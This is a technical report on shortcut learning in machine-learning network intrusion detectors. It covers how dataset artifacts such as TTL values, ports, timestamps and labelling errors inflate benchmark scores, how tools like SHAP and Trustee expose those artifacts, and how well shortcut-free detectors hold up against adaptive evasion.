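# Removing shortcuts from network intrusion detectors, and whether the result withstands an adaptive attacker

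## What does an intrusion detector learn from, and what counts as a shortcut?

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when part of it looks like an attack. It reads only the traffic, so nobody has to install it on every machine it protects. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes two traditional designs. Signature-based systems compare traffic with stored descriptions of known attacks, so they raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly-based systems model normal traffic and flag departures from it, so they can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. Experts have to maintain both kinds when the rules are written by hand, which is largely why researchers turned to machine learning. This report is about machine-learning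 detectors, which learn from recorded traffic to label new traffic as benign or malicious.

Such models often reach near-perfect scores on benchmark recordings and then do badly on an unfamiliar network. One cause is that recordings contain coincidental patterns. If a laboratory launches nearly all its attacks from one machine, a model can score well by recognising the machine. Researchers call this a shortcut. They have tried to remove shortcuts by deleting or disguising the suspect features, by varying the training data, and by averaging predictions over the values a suspect feature might have taken. Most of these studies test whether the repaired detector copes with a different network, but a detector also faces attackers, some of whom know the published research.

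### From packets to a label

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. A packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which hold what the network and the receiver need to deliver it. The Internet Protocol (IP) header contains the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. Much traffic, including most logins and email, also has a Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) header, with a port number for each end. Ports identify application services and distinguish connections between the same machines, according to the RFC Editor's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*.

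Time-to-live (TTL) is a counter in the IP header that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sender's operating system sets it to a default value, and each hop subtracts one. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, give the common defaults as 64 for Linux and Mac, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 62 probably left a Linux or Mac machine two hops away, and the number has no bearing on whether its sender meant harm. The TCP window size field gives the amount of data the sender is ready to receive. Its starting value differs between operating systems, so it is also a clue to the kind of machine.

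"Timestamp" can mean two things. One is an optional TCP header field where the sender records the time on its own clock, which can identify the device. The other is the time when monitoring equipment saw each packet, which in a laboratory recording reveals when the researchers ran each experiment.

Some detectors work on raw packet bytes, but many take flows as their input. A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. Network equipment routinely produces flow records, and *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets out a standard way to send them to a collector. To build a detector, researchers save packets to a capture file, and a program sorts them into flows, typically by the two addresses, the two ports and the protocol. The program then computes statistics such as the flow's duration, the bytes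 sent in each direction, packet sizes and the gaps between packets. These form one row of numbers per flow, called the feature vector. In training, every row also has a label, and the model fits a function from row to label. In use, the model gives each new row a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) sorted the 81 usable features of one benchmark by the kind of information they carry. Their data were 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. Six features identified the hosts, two were ports, twelve described protocols and applications, and six were absolute times. The other 55 were behavioural, meaning that they reflect what the traffic does. A port scan, for example, produces a rapid series of short connections whichever machine runs it.

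The labels come from the people who ran the experiment, who know which machine attacked and when. Roy and Minu note that the labelling rules for some older benchmarks depended on the attacker's address and the recording interval. In those benchmarks, an address can predict the label because the label was computed from it.

### Scores, and why rare attacks spoil them

Testing a detector yields four counts: attack flows it flags (true positives, TP), attack flows it misses (false negatives, FN), benign flows it flags (false positives, FP) and benign flows it does not flag (true negatives, TN). The usual scores are ratios of these counts.

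- Recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of attacks that the detector catches.
- Precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of alarms that are real.
- The false-positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, is the share of benign flows that set off an alarm.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either is low.
- Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of F1 over the classes, here benign and malicious.

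Roy and Minu preferred macro-F1 to accuracy because 79.49% of their flows were benign, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would be 79.49% accurate. Its F1 would be about 0.89 on the benign class and zero on attacks, which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

Real networks are far more lopsided than that. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. A detector that catches all 20 intrusive records with a false-positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 1,000 benign records, so its precision is 20/1,020, or roughly 2%. Raising precision to two thirds requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision to 58%, so false alarms affect precision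 much more than misses do.

Most learned detectors have fallen far short of this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), a follow-up to Axelsson's argument, reports typical false-positive rates around 1 in 100 and rare exceptions around 1 in 1,000.

 At 1 in 100, Axelsson's installation would see about 10,000 false alarms a day beside its 20 true ones.

Field data support this. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts from the security team of an American supercomputing centre. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them concerned successful attacks, so the events analysts are looking for appear to be rare. The remaining alerts were not all false positives, since at least 27% of the alerts concerned real attempts that failed and 49% were correct matches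 with an innocent explanation.

The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks are common in them. Attacks made up 3.98% and 11.95% of flows in the two collections that Atif and Ali used. Atif and Ali sampled both classes equally so that a change in class balance could not be mistaken for a change in traffic. They point out that precision measured on these balanced samples can be used to compare models but does not estimate the precision an operator would see.

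### A definition of a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and breaks down in harder conditions. For traffic it is convenient to start from the feature. Write $Y$ for the label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) and $S$ for some feature. $S$ is a shortcut feature if it depends on the label in the training data,

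$$P_{\text{train}}(S \mid Y=1) \neq P_{\text{train}}(S \mid Y=0),$$

for reasons unconnected with the attack, and this dependence does not hold in deployment. It may vanish there, weaken or reverse.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, made the idea exact by stating what may change and what may not. In the notation of traffic, let $B$ be the behavioural content and $X$ everything the model receives. The possible deployment distributions are then all those of the form

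$$P_{\text{train}}(Y)\; P(S \mid Y)\; P_{\text{train}}(B \mid Y)\; P_{\text{train}}(X \mid B, S),$$

where $P(S \mid Y)$ is free and the rest stays as it was in training. Attacks are as common as before and behave as before; only the link between shortcut and label moves. Makar and colleagues call a predictor risk-invariant if its expected loss is the same for every choice of $P(S \mid Y)$. A model that ignores $S$ has this property automatically.

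Their set-up also requires every combination of shortcut and label to occur in training. If one machine had sent every attack flow and no benign flow, "comes from this machine" and "is an attack" would be indistinguishable in the data. Recorded traffic can come close to this. In Roy and Minu's benchmark, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one category.

A feature that depends strongly on the label is not necessarily a shortcut, because good behavioural features do too. Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Bias in the Shadows*, measure this dependence as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. They treat a high value as grounds for suspicion, then check whether the feature has a plausible connection with the class and whether its behaviour is stable across datasets. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the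 detector's purpose. A filter meant to block one known hostile network, for example, should use the IP address. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe a model that learns an IP range because most attacks in its data came from one region, and note that a correlation that is spurious for one objective may be a valid signal for another.

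### A worked example with two features

A simple model with two yes-or-no features can show the problem. In this model, malicious and benign flows are equally likely. The behavioural feature $B$, which might record a rapid series of connections, is 1 for 80% of malicious flows and 20% of benign ones. The shortcut $S$, which might record a TTL typical of the laboratory's attack machine, is 1 for 95% of malicious flows and 5% of benign ones. The two features are independent within each class.

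Because of that independence, Bayes' rule lets the evidence add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "malicious" over that of "benign":

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid B,S)}{P(Y=0\mid B,S)} = \log\frac{P(B\mid Y=1)}{P(B\mid Y=0)} + \log\frac{P(S\mid Y=1)}{P(S\mid Y=0)}.$$

Because the two classes are equally common, the prior adds nothing to the log-odds. $B$ adds $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ when it is 1 and subtracts the same amount when it is 0. $S$ works the same way, with a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for the general case, with one term for the label-relevant content and another that depends only on the shortcut's value.

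Since 2.94 exceeds 1.39, $B$ can never outweigh $S$. When the two disagree, the odds are still 19 to 4 in favour of the label that $S$ indicates. $B$ changes the classifier's confidence but never its decision, so the best possible classifier on the training data follows $S$ and is right 95% of the time. This happens even if the learning algorithm has no faults. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, lists noisier relevant features among the reasons models take shortcuts, and $B$ is the noisier feature here. Giving up $S$ lowers accuracy on the recording by 15 points, so a developer who looks only at the benchmark has no reason to do it.

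On a network where $S$ is unrelated to the label and is 1 for half of all flows, the detector's accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy would be the same for any other frequency of $S$, because whatever the detector gains on one class it loses on the other. If instead an attacker always sets $S$ to 0 and benign traffic stays as it was, recall falls to zero.

| Classifier and traffic | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
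|---|---|---|---|
| Follows $S$, training traffic | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Follows $S$, $S$ unrelated to label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows $S$, attacker sets $S$ to 0 | 47.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Uses $B$ alone, all three cases | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The classifier in the bottom row has a 20% false-positive rate, which is too high for deployment. Real detectors combine dozens of behavioural features, and the numbers here were chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

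### Shifts that happen and shifts that somebody chooses

A distribution shift is any difference between a detector's training traffic and the traffic it processes in use. Ordinary shifts would occur with a different detector or with none. For example, a company replaces its laptops, a router adds a hop, or a new video service changes packet sizes.

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) give three characteristics of the shift an attacker causes: only the malicious samples change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and it is meant to make that classifier fail. Their attacker starts by probing, which means submitting samples and watching the response. Very little probing would be needed to completely defeat the classifier that follows $S$, since the attacker only has to discover that flows with $S$ at 0 get through.

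Accuracy is similar in the example's two situations, at 50% under the ordinary shift and 47.5% under the chosen one, but the alarms differ in a way that favours the attacker. Under the ordinary shift, half of all benign flows set off an alarm, and an operator would notice within minutes. Under the chosen shift, the false-positive rate stays at its usual 5% and no attack sets off an alarm. If attacks made up one flow in a thousand, accuracy under the chosen shift would be about 94.9%, even with every attack getting through.

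Success against one kind of shift also does not carry over to the other. Atif and Ali compared gradient-boosted decision trees with a fine-tuned language model on the same flow features. The trees did better on a second network, and the language model did better when the researchers altered attack flows to evade detection.

Makar and colleagues' family of distributions includes the case where $S$ is 0 in every malicious flow, so a risk-invariant detector performs no worse against an attacker who can alter only the shortcut $S$. But the family also holds $P(B \mid Y)$ fixed. This assumption is reasonable for a change of laptops, but much less so for an attacker who can slow down a scan, within whatever limits the attack imposes.

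## Which accidents of data collection do detectors learn?

Researchers seldom train detectors on traffic from a working network, because the packets contain private data and even experts struggle to say which flows were malicious. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, reviewed 89 public datasets and found that most available data comes from laboratory testbeds. A testbed is a small network where scripts imitate ordinary users and the researchers launch the attacks themselves.

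CIC-IDS2017 is a typical case. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page lists four attacking machines and a five-day timetable, with only normal activity on Monday and attacks from Tuesday to Friday. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still ranks the dataset among the most used benchmarks. It is also less varied than its size suggests. After that study removed duplicates and flows with contradictory labels from a corrected release, 1,432,904 benign flows remained, but only 7,695 port-scan flows and 104 web-attack flows.

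### Few machines, a fixed timetable and repetitive tools

In a testbed, each machine usually either attacks or receives attacks throughout the recording. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on one feature at a time and found that the source address alone often gave a perfect score.

Deleting the address leaves other traces of the machine. Operating systems pick source ports from different ranges. On the first author's computers, the range was 32768 to 60999 for Linux and 1025 to 65535 for Windows, so a source port of 5000 would rule out the Linux machine. D'hooge and colleagues reached between 60% and over 90% accuracy with the source port alone. A packet's checksum, a number used to detect errors, also depends partly on its source and destination addresses.

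Detectors can also use the data-collection timetable as a shortcut. Using time features alone, D'hooge and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 85% or more on the other datasets.

Attack tools also produce repetitive traffic. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, use a SYN flood to explain why this matters. A TCP connection opens with three packets: a request (SYN), a reply (SYN-ACK) and a confirmation (ACK). In a SYN flood, the attacker sends masses of requests and never confirms, which ties up the server. Each request looks legitimate, and only the missing confirmations reveal the attack. A detector that looks at single packets and still scores nearly 100% must be using something else, such as an address. Yet 10 of the 68 studies that Kostas and colleagues reviewed used individual packet features.

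Researchers tested identifying features on a dataset that records each attack in several separate sessions. Most of the features predicted the label well when the researchers mixed two sessions and split the packets at random, but most did much worse when they trained on one session and tested on the other. The journal version of the study, *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalization* (2025), reports falls in performance of more than 90% between sessions.

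Finally, detectors learn labelling errors. Flows are usually labelled by address and time, so whatever else the attacking machine was doing at the time is labelled as an attack too. In ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the routine queries that turn names into addresses (Domain Name System, or DNS, lookups) are consistently labelled malicious. A detector trained on those labels learns to raise alarms at harmless lookups.

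### Six design smells

The ToN-IoT finding comes from the most thorough audit of these problems, *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024). Flood, Engelen and colleagues examined more than 65 attack classes in seven well-cited datasets. They grouped similar flows and traced an example from each group back to the original packets. They call the recurring problems "design smells", after the programmers' term for signs of questionable design.

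| Smell | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | A tool repeats nearly the same attack | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 hit one web page |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack nearly determines the label | Protocol and TTL separate the two classes in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy |
| Unclear ground truth | The attack class contains background traffic | DNS requests make up 55% of working flows in ToN-IoT's denial-of-service class |
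| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what the flow does | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of an infiltration as benign |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails and leaves only a trivial exchange | FTP password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ran against a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults add irrelevant variation | Over 34% of TCP traffic in Bot-IoT consists of retransmissions, against a usual 3% at most |

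Only some of these accidents create shortcuts. Artificial diversity instead makes a dataset look harder than it is, because a few damaged flows keep models just short of a perfect score, which makes a complicated design seem justified.

Flood and colleagues measured dependent features by training a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on one feature at a time and recording the best F1 for each attack class. In CIC-IDS2017, the best single feature scored at least 0.96 for nine of the twelve classes large enough to measure. One comparison makes it hard to believe that such high scores reflect real attack behaviour. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window size identified a denial-of-service tool called Hulk almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, which contains the same attack and feature, a forest trained on window size classified no Hulk flows correctly.

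Flood and colleagues also reran published experiments, including one on LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines overwhelm a service with traffic. LUCID takes ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow, or 100 numbers. Because the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 all requested the same page, about 97% of the attack flows had replies within 1% of 11,595 bytes in total, a size that no benign flow had. Flood and colleagues replaced the 100 numbers with three (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) and the neural network with a random forest. Both detectors were 99.7% accurate. Most of the remaining errors were failed connections, and without those the forest made no mistakes. This dataset therefore cannot be used to show that LUCID's complexity helps, but the result does not mean that LUCID is a bad detector.

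Their second case, CADE, looks for traffic unlike its training data. Its developers trained it on benign traffic and two kinds of attack, then tested whether it would detect a third, but they left the timestamp in the data. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without timestamps, on both the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a version with corrected labels and features. The table gives the F1 score for each unseen attack.

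| Unseen attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| Hulk denial of service | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

Flood and colleagues conclude that performance degrades severely in every set-up except the original. Their figures support this for SSH guessing, but on the corrected data CADE detects the other two attacks almost perfectly without a timestamp. The infiltration row suggests that two faults, the wrong labels and the timestamp, were interacting. When a label is wrong, the flow's content does not explain it but the time of capture may, so a model needs the timestamp to reproduce the errors. When the labels are correct, the model can do without the timestamp. The high scores in the last column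 still do not prove that CADE learned behaviour, because Hulk is the attack that can be identified from window size alone in this dataset.

A third experiment concerns evasion by attackers. AJSMA changes attack flows so that a detector misclassifies them, using the detector's internal gradients to choose the changes. On UNSW-NB15 it always succeeded against the neural network whose gradients it had used, but its success rate fell to 79% on other networks and 17% on decision trees. Flood and colleagues used a much cruder method, which gave every attack flow the TTL values of benign traffic, relabelled its protocol as UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP, and adjusted the round-trip times to match. This evaded every model every time, without access to any of them. However, they edited rows in a dataset, not real traffic, and an exploit written for a TCP service would not normally work over UDP.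 A real attacker could easily set a different TTL, but the experiment did not test that change by itself.

### What a port number alone can do

Most researchers know to remove IP addresses before training, but many keep the destination port. D'hooge and colleagues took ten datasets, kept only the destination port and the label, and balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%. NSL-KDD has no port feature, so they used its equivalent, the service name. They then trained a random forest of ten trees. The false-positive rates below follow from the other two columns, because the classes are equal in size.

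| Dataset | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 93.7% | 1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 99.1% | 15% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 9% |
| NSL-KDD, random split | 90.0% | 90.1% | 10% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 93.3% | 14% |
| UNSW-NB15, full version | 75.7% | 82.3% | 31% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | 100% | 57% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 81.4% | 39% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 90.0% | 49% |
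| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 34.0% | 1% |

D'hooge and colleagues summarise the range as 70 to 100%, which is slightly generous, because ISCX-IDS2012 as a whole falls below 70% and one of its subsets reached only 57.9%. None of these one-feature classifiers would be usable in practice, given how rare attacks are. But a full model has the same feature available and will use it, so its published score includes whatever the port contributes.

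The port predicts attacks so well because the testbeds' simulated users visit a few services, while a port scan tries hundreds of ports. An unusual port therefore nearly always means an attack. CIDDS-002, whose only attacks are port scans, has the highest score. The shortcut fails when attacks and users share a service. In the lowest-scoring ISCX-IDS2012 subset, 32,034 of 32,183 attack flows went to port 80, the standard web port, which the simulated users also used for browsing.

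Training and testing on a random split of one recording hides the problem. NSL-KDD has a separate test set that includes attacks on different services, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 75.4% on that set. UNSW-NB15's official split omits the port but keeps a service name, and a detector using only the service name scored 56.7% on it.

### Patterns left by one bot and one capture program

*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li, 2026) reports a shortcut in the packet sequences of CIC-IDS2017. Botnet traffic in that dataset, which hijacked machines exchange with their controller, often contains three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes. Searching for that sequence, without any machine learning, finds the botnet flows with 88.57% recall and 93.34% precision.

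The pattern does come from the bot, so it would be a reasonable signature for that program in that configuration, but it describes botnets in general poorly. Yan and colleagues point out that a single lost packet can break the sequence, and a different bot may never produce it.

They found clearer accidents in CIC-DoH, a dataset of encrypted DNS traffic whose malicious flows come from three tools that smuggle data inside DNS queries. Malicious flows often lasted more than 500 seconds, while most benign ones were far shorter. One tool always used a TCP window size of 501, which hardly any benign flow had. The capture software also marked the lowest network layer as "eth", for Ethernet, in benign packets and as "sll", which a Linux capture mode adds, in malicious ones, a difference that depends only on how somebody saved the file.

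LUCID uses all three kinds of information. On a dataset built from CIC-DoH, it reached an F1 of 94.89% with a false-positive rate of 0.53%. When Yan and colleagues perturbed or removed the three features, F1 fell below 50% and the false-positive rate rose above 1%. They had designed the dataset to be demanding, using one browser and one smuggling tool for training and a different browser and two other tools for testing. But all the data came from the same laboratory, so artifacts of the capture process could appear in both the training and test sets.

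The drop probably overstates LUCID's dependence on accidents. The "sll" marker is unrelated to malice, but a tool that smuggles data might well hold a connection open for a long time. Removing the timing feature may therefore have taken away some real evidence along with the shortcut.

### Do newer datasets have the same faults?

Most of the datasets above date from 2009 to 2021, and researchers have repaired some of them. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* describes faults in the labelling and the packet capture, and corrected releases now exist. But corrections cannot add attackers or make the tools more varied.

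Newer datasets have many of the same flaws. In the device-network benchmark that Roy and Minu audited in 2026, one machine again sent nearly all the attacks, and they again ran one after another. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that HIKARI-2021 contains features that seem to act as record identifiers. In CICIoT2023, according to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), neighbouring flows from one capture are near-duplicates, so a random split puts nearly identical flows in the training and test sets. In the related field of encrypted-traffic classification, *SoK* (2026) audited 13 public datasets and found that common ways of labelling and filtering flows can mislead researchers about which method is better.

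Using real traffic does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Yan and colleagues also used a private dataset from working networks, in which the malicious traffic came from several monitored suspicious addresses. A detector could learn to rely on anything else those machines had in common.

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) removed identifiers from versions of CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT and found that no remaining feature separated the classes with an AUC above about 0.81. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result seems to conflict with the near-perfect single features that Flood and colleagues found, but it does not rule out such shortcuts, because the two measures differ. If an AUC comes straight from a feature's values, it is high only when attacks tend to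 lie at one end of the range. The 11,595-byte replies could lie in the middle of the benign sizes and give an AUC near 0.5, while a decision tree isolates them with two cuts. Flood and colleagues also tested each attack class separately.

Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, found intrusion benchmarks less complex than even simple benchmarks from other fields. Goldschmidt and Chudá expect future datasets to share some of the flaws of existing ones, because the causes (private data, uncertain labels and differences between networks) will persist.

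### When a port or an address is real evidence

Some researchers object to removing ports from the model. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) calls port-targeting a basic fingerprint of many attacks, because password guessing concentrates on ports such as 22 and 3389, and web attacks concentrate on 80 and 443. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) keeps the destination port as context for the other features.

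D'hooge and colleagues concede that the argument has some theoretical merit. An attacker who wants to guess SSH passwords has to contact the port where the SSH server is listening. But, as in the earlier two-feature example, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more common the feature is in attack flows than in benign ones. The attack largely determines the first frequency, and the network determines the second. Suppose that in the laboratory every password-guessing flow goes to port 22, and one benign flow in 1,000 does. A flow to port 22 is then 1,000 times as likely under attack. On a company network where administrators and backup jobs send a tenth of all benign flows to port 22, it is only ten times as likely. If one flow in 1,000 is an attack, about half of all flows to port 22 are malicious in the laboratory and about 1% on the company network. The attack is the same on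 both networks, but a detector that learned the laboratory's ratio would badly overestimate how strongly port 22 indicates an attack when used at the company.

This also explains why a port can pass one test and fail another. Kostas and colleagues found that the destination port still identified Telnet password guessing and web flooding when they trained on one session and tested on another. But both sessions came from the same testbed, with the same simulated users.

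D'hooge and colleagues recommend leaving the port out altogether. They argue that the port is uninformative if attacks and benign traffic use each port equally, and a shortcut if they do not. The first claim is too strong, because a feature that is useless alone can still help in combination with others. Many short connections in quick succession may be ordinary on port 443, where browsers load web pages, but suspicious on port 22. A detector can learn that difference only from data that includes benign traffic on the attacked service, so Flood and colleagues ask dataset authors to include it.

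How a model represents the port also matters. A single flow's port number is weak evidence of scanning, while the number of different ports that one machine tries within a minute describes what a scan does. Even that count has limits, because a scan that looks for one service on many machines might touch only one port. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed one detected scan in which the number of distinct ports counted against the correct answer and the number of events in the time window counted for it.

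Addresses are legitimate evidence in fewer situations. An operator may know that a certain server never starts connections to the outside, and its address is then legitimate evidence for as long as that stays true. The attacker's address in a laboratory recording has no such justification. Many recordings use private addresses, which unrelated networks reuse freely, so the same address may belong to a printer elsewhere. Whether timestamps are legitimate also depends on the situation. Flood and colleagues accept them for UGR'16, where traffic follows regular cycles, but not for CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where they only reflect the researchers' timetable.

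A feature's score on the original recording cannot settle these cases. Atif and Ali found that TTL, packet lengths and window sizes each predicted the label well on their own, but the scores could not show whether a feature identified a machine or reflected an attack's behaviour. They used performance on a second network to decide. That is the right test for a detector that has to work on many networks, but it can reject features that are reliable on one. A company that trains a detector on its own traffic, for its own use, should test it on later traffic from the same network, and may find good reason to keep the port as a feature.

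## What happens when suspect features are deleted or perturbed?

Developers have to find shortcuts before they can remove them. Addresses and capture times are obvious suspects, but few people would guess that a reply of 11,595 bytes identifies the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017. Researchers therefore check which features a trained model uses, or which ones predict the label in the data, and then delete or disguise the suspicious ones.

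### Scoring features by importance

A widely used diagnostic tool is SHAP, which splits a model's output for one flow into a contribution from each feature. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(A)$ the model's average output when only the features in $A$ are available. The contribution of feature $j$ is

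$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding feature $j$ to the set $A$. The fraction weights the sets so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added. To rank features for the whole model, researchers average the absolute values of the contributions over many flows.

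In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues show how perturbing a single feature can expose a shortcut. They trained gradient-boosted trees on CTU-13, which contains traffic from virtual machines running real botnet malware. The model reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' recall) of 86.4%. According to SHAP, it relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the flow's start time. The model gave one benign flow a 65% probability of being malicious. When the researchers moved that flow's start time back four weeks and changed nothing else, the probability fell to 6%.

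They then retrained the model without the start time and source port, and balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. They call this an improvement because the two features had only made the model look better than it was. They are probably right, since operating systems assign source ports more or less arbitrarily and a start time from 2011 will not recur. But the lower score doesn't support their view, because deleting legitimate features would have lowered it too.

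The explanations are also uncertain. LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple model to the predictions around a single flow. When Nadeem and colleagues compared the three most important features for 140 flows, SHAP and LIME disagreed 25.5% of the time. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to the state of the connection, while LIME gave that feature almost none.

### Copying the model into a small decision tree

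An importance score doesn't show how a model combines its features. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, addressed this with Trustee, which imitates any trained model with a decision tree small enough to read. Trustee replaces the labels in the training data with the model's own predictions and trains a tree on a random sample. It finds flows where the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the data again so that later trees give them more weight, and repeats. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity (the F1 score measured against the model's predictions) and prunes it to the branches that handle the most flows. Because a single tree could reflect an unusual sample, Trustee runs the whole procedure several times and outputs the tree that agrees best with the others.

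One intrusion detector that Jacobs and colleagues tested treats each header bit of a flow's first five packets as a separate feature, 4,480 in all. Its F1 on CIC-IDS2017 was 0.999. The top of Trustee's tree tested bits of the TTL field, which separated the classes because the attacks came from outside the recorded network and the benign traffic from inside. Jacobs and colleagues deleted those bits and retrained, then did the same with other prominent bits until only the TCP options field remained. F1 was still 0.990, because so many header bits reflected the laboratory setup.

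The original detector had an average F1 of only 0.282 on about 4,000 flows from a university campus, and it caught none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Jacobs and colleagues did not run the reduced detectors on the campus traffic, so it is unknown whether the deletions would have helped there.

A tree can also match a model's predictions without relying on the same features. In another case, a neural network separated VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's predictions from only three bytes of each session. But when the researchers overwrote those three bytes in the VPN sessions, the network's F1 stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The non-VPN recordings all had an Ethernet header, which about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked.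 This shifted the position of everything that followed, so the two classes differed at many bytes, of which the tree used three.

Kumar and Thing (2024) later applied both Trustee and SHAP to neural-network intrusion detectors.

Researchers can also respond to such a diagnosis by changing how they collect data instead of deleting the feature. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four attack detectors that used almost nothing but TTL, because nearly all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same value. A further round of decision trees relied on the TCP window size in the server's first packet, so the researchers changed their data collection to remove this second shortcut. They judged the packet-size features that ranked highest afterwards to be meaningful signs of repetitive brute-force requests. This approach keeps the feature available in case it carries real evidence,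 but it requires recording new traffic.

### An important feature may be a good one

SHAP and Trustee describe what a model uses. In the two-feature example from the start of this report, the shortcut had a weight of 2.94 and the behavioural feature 1.39, so the shortcut would rank first. If the laboratory had mixed its machines better, the behavioural feature would have ranked first. A developer who looked only at the ranking could not tell whether the top feature was a shortcut.

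Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested whether important features carry over to another dataset. They trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 to recognise benign traffic and seven kinds of attack, then tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Macro-F1 was as high as 0.994 on the original dataset. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest with all 80 features scored 0.127. Keeping only its 20 most important features raised this to 0.166, and deleting the ports from those 20 raised it to 0.208. The random forest scored 0.122 with 20 features chosen by hand. XGBoost, a gradient-boosting method, scored 0.119 with all the features and did no better with any of the reduced sets.

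The ports ranked among the most influential features, yet deleting them helped about as much as deleting the 60 least important features. Part of the gain from deleting ports may be an accident of data preparation, because Kılıç and Şengül replaced port numbers missing from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with zeros, which could mislead any model that uses ports. In any case, a detector with a macro-F1 of 0.208 is useless in practice. The importance ranking was very stable, as samples of 400 and 10,000 flows produced the same top 20 features for the random forest. However, both samples came from CIC-IDS2017, so the agreement could not show whether the features would work on other datasets.

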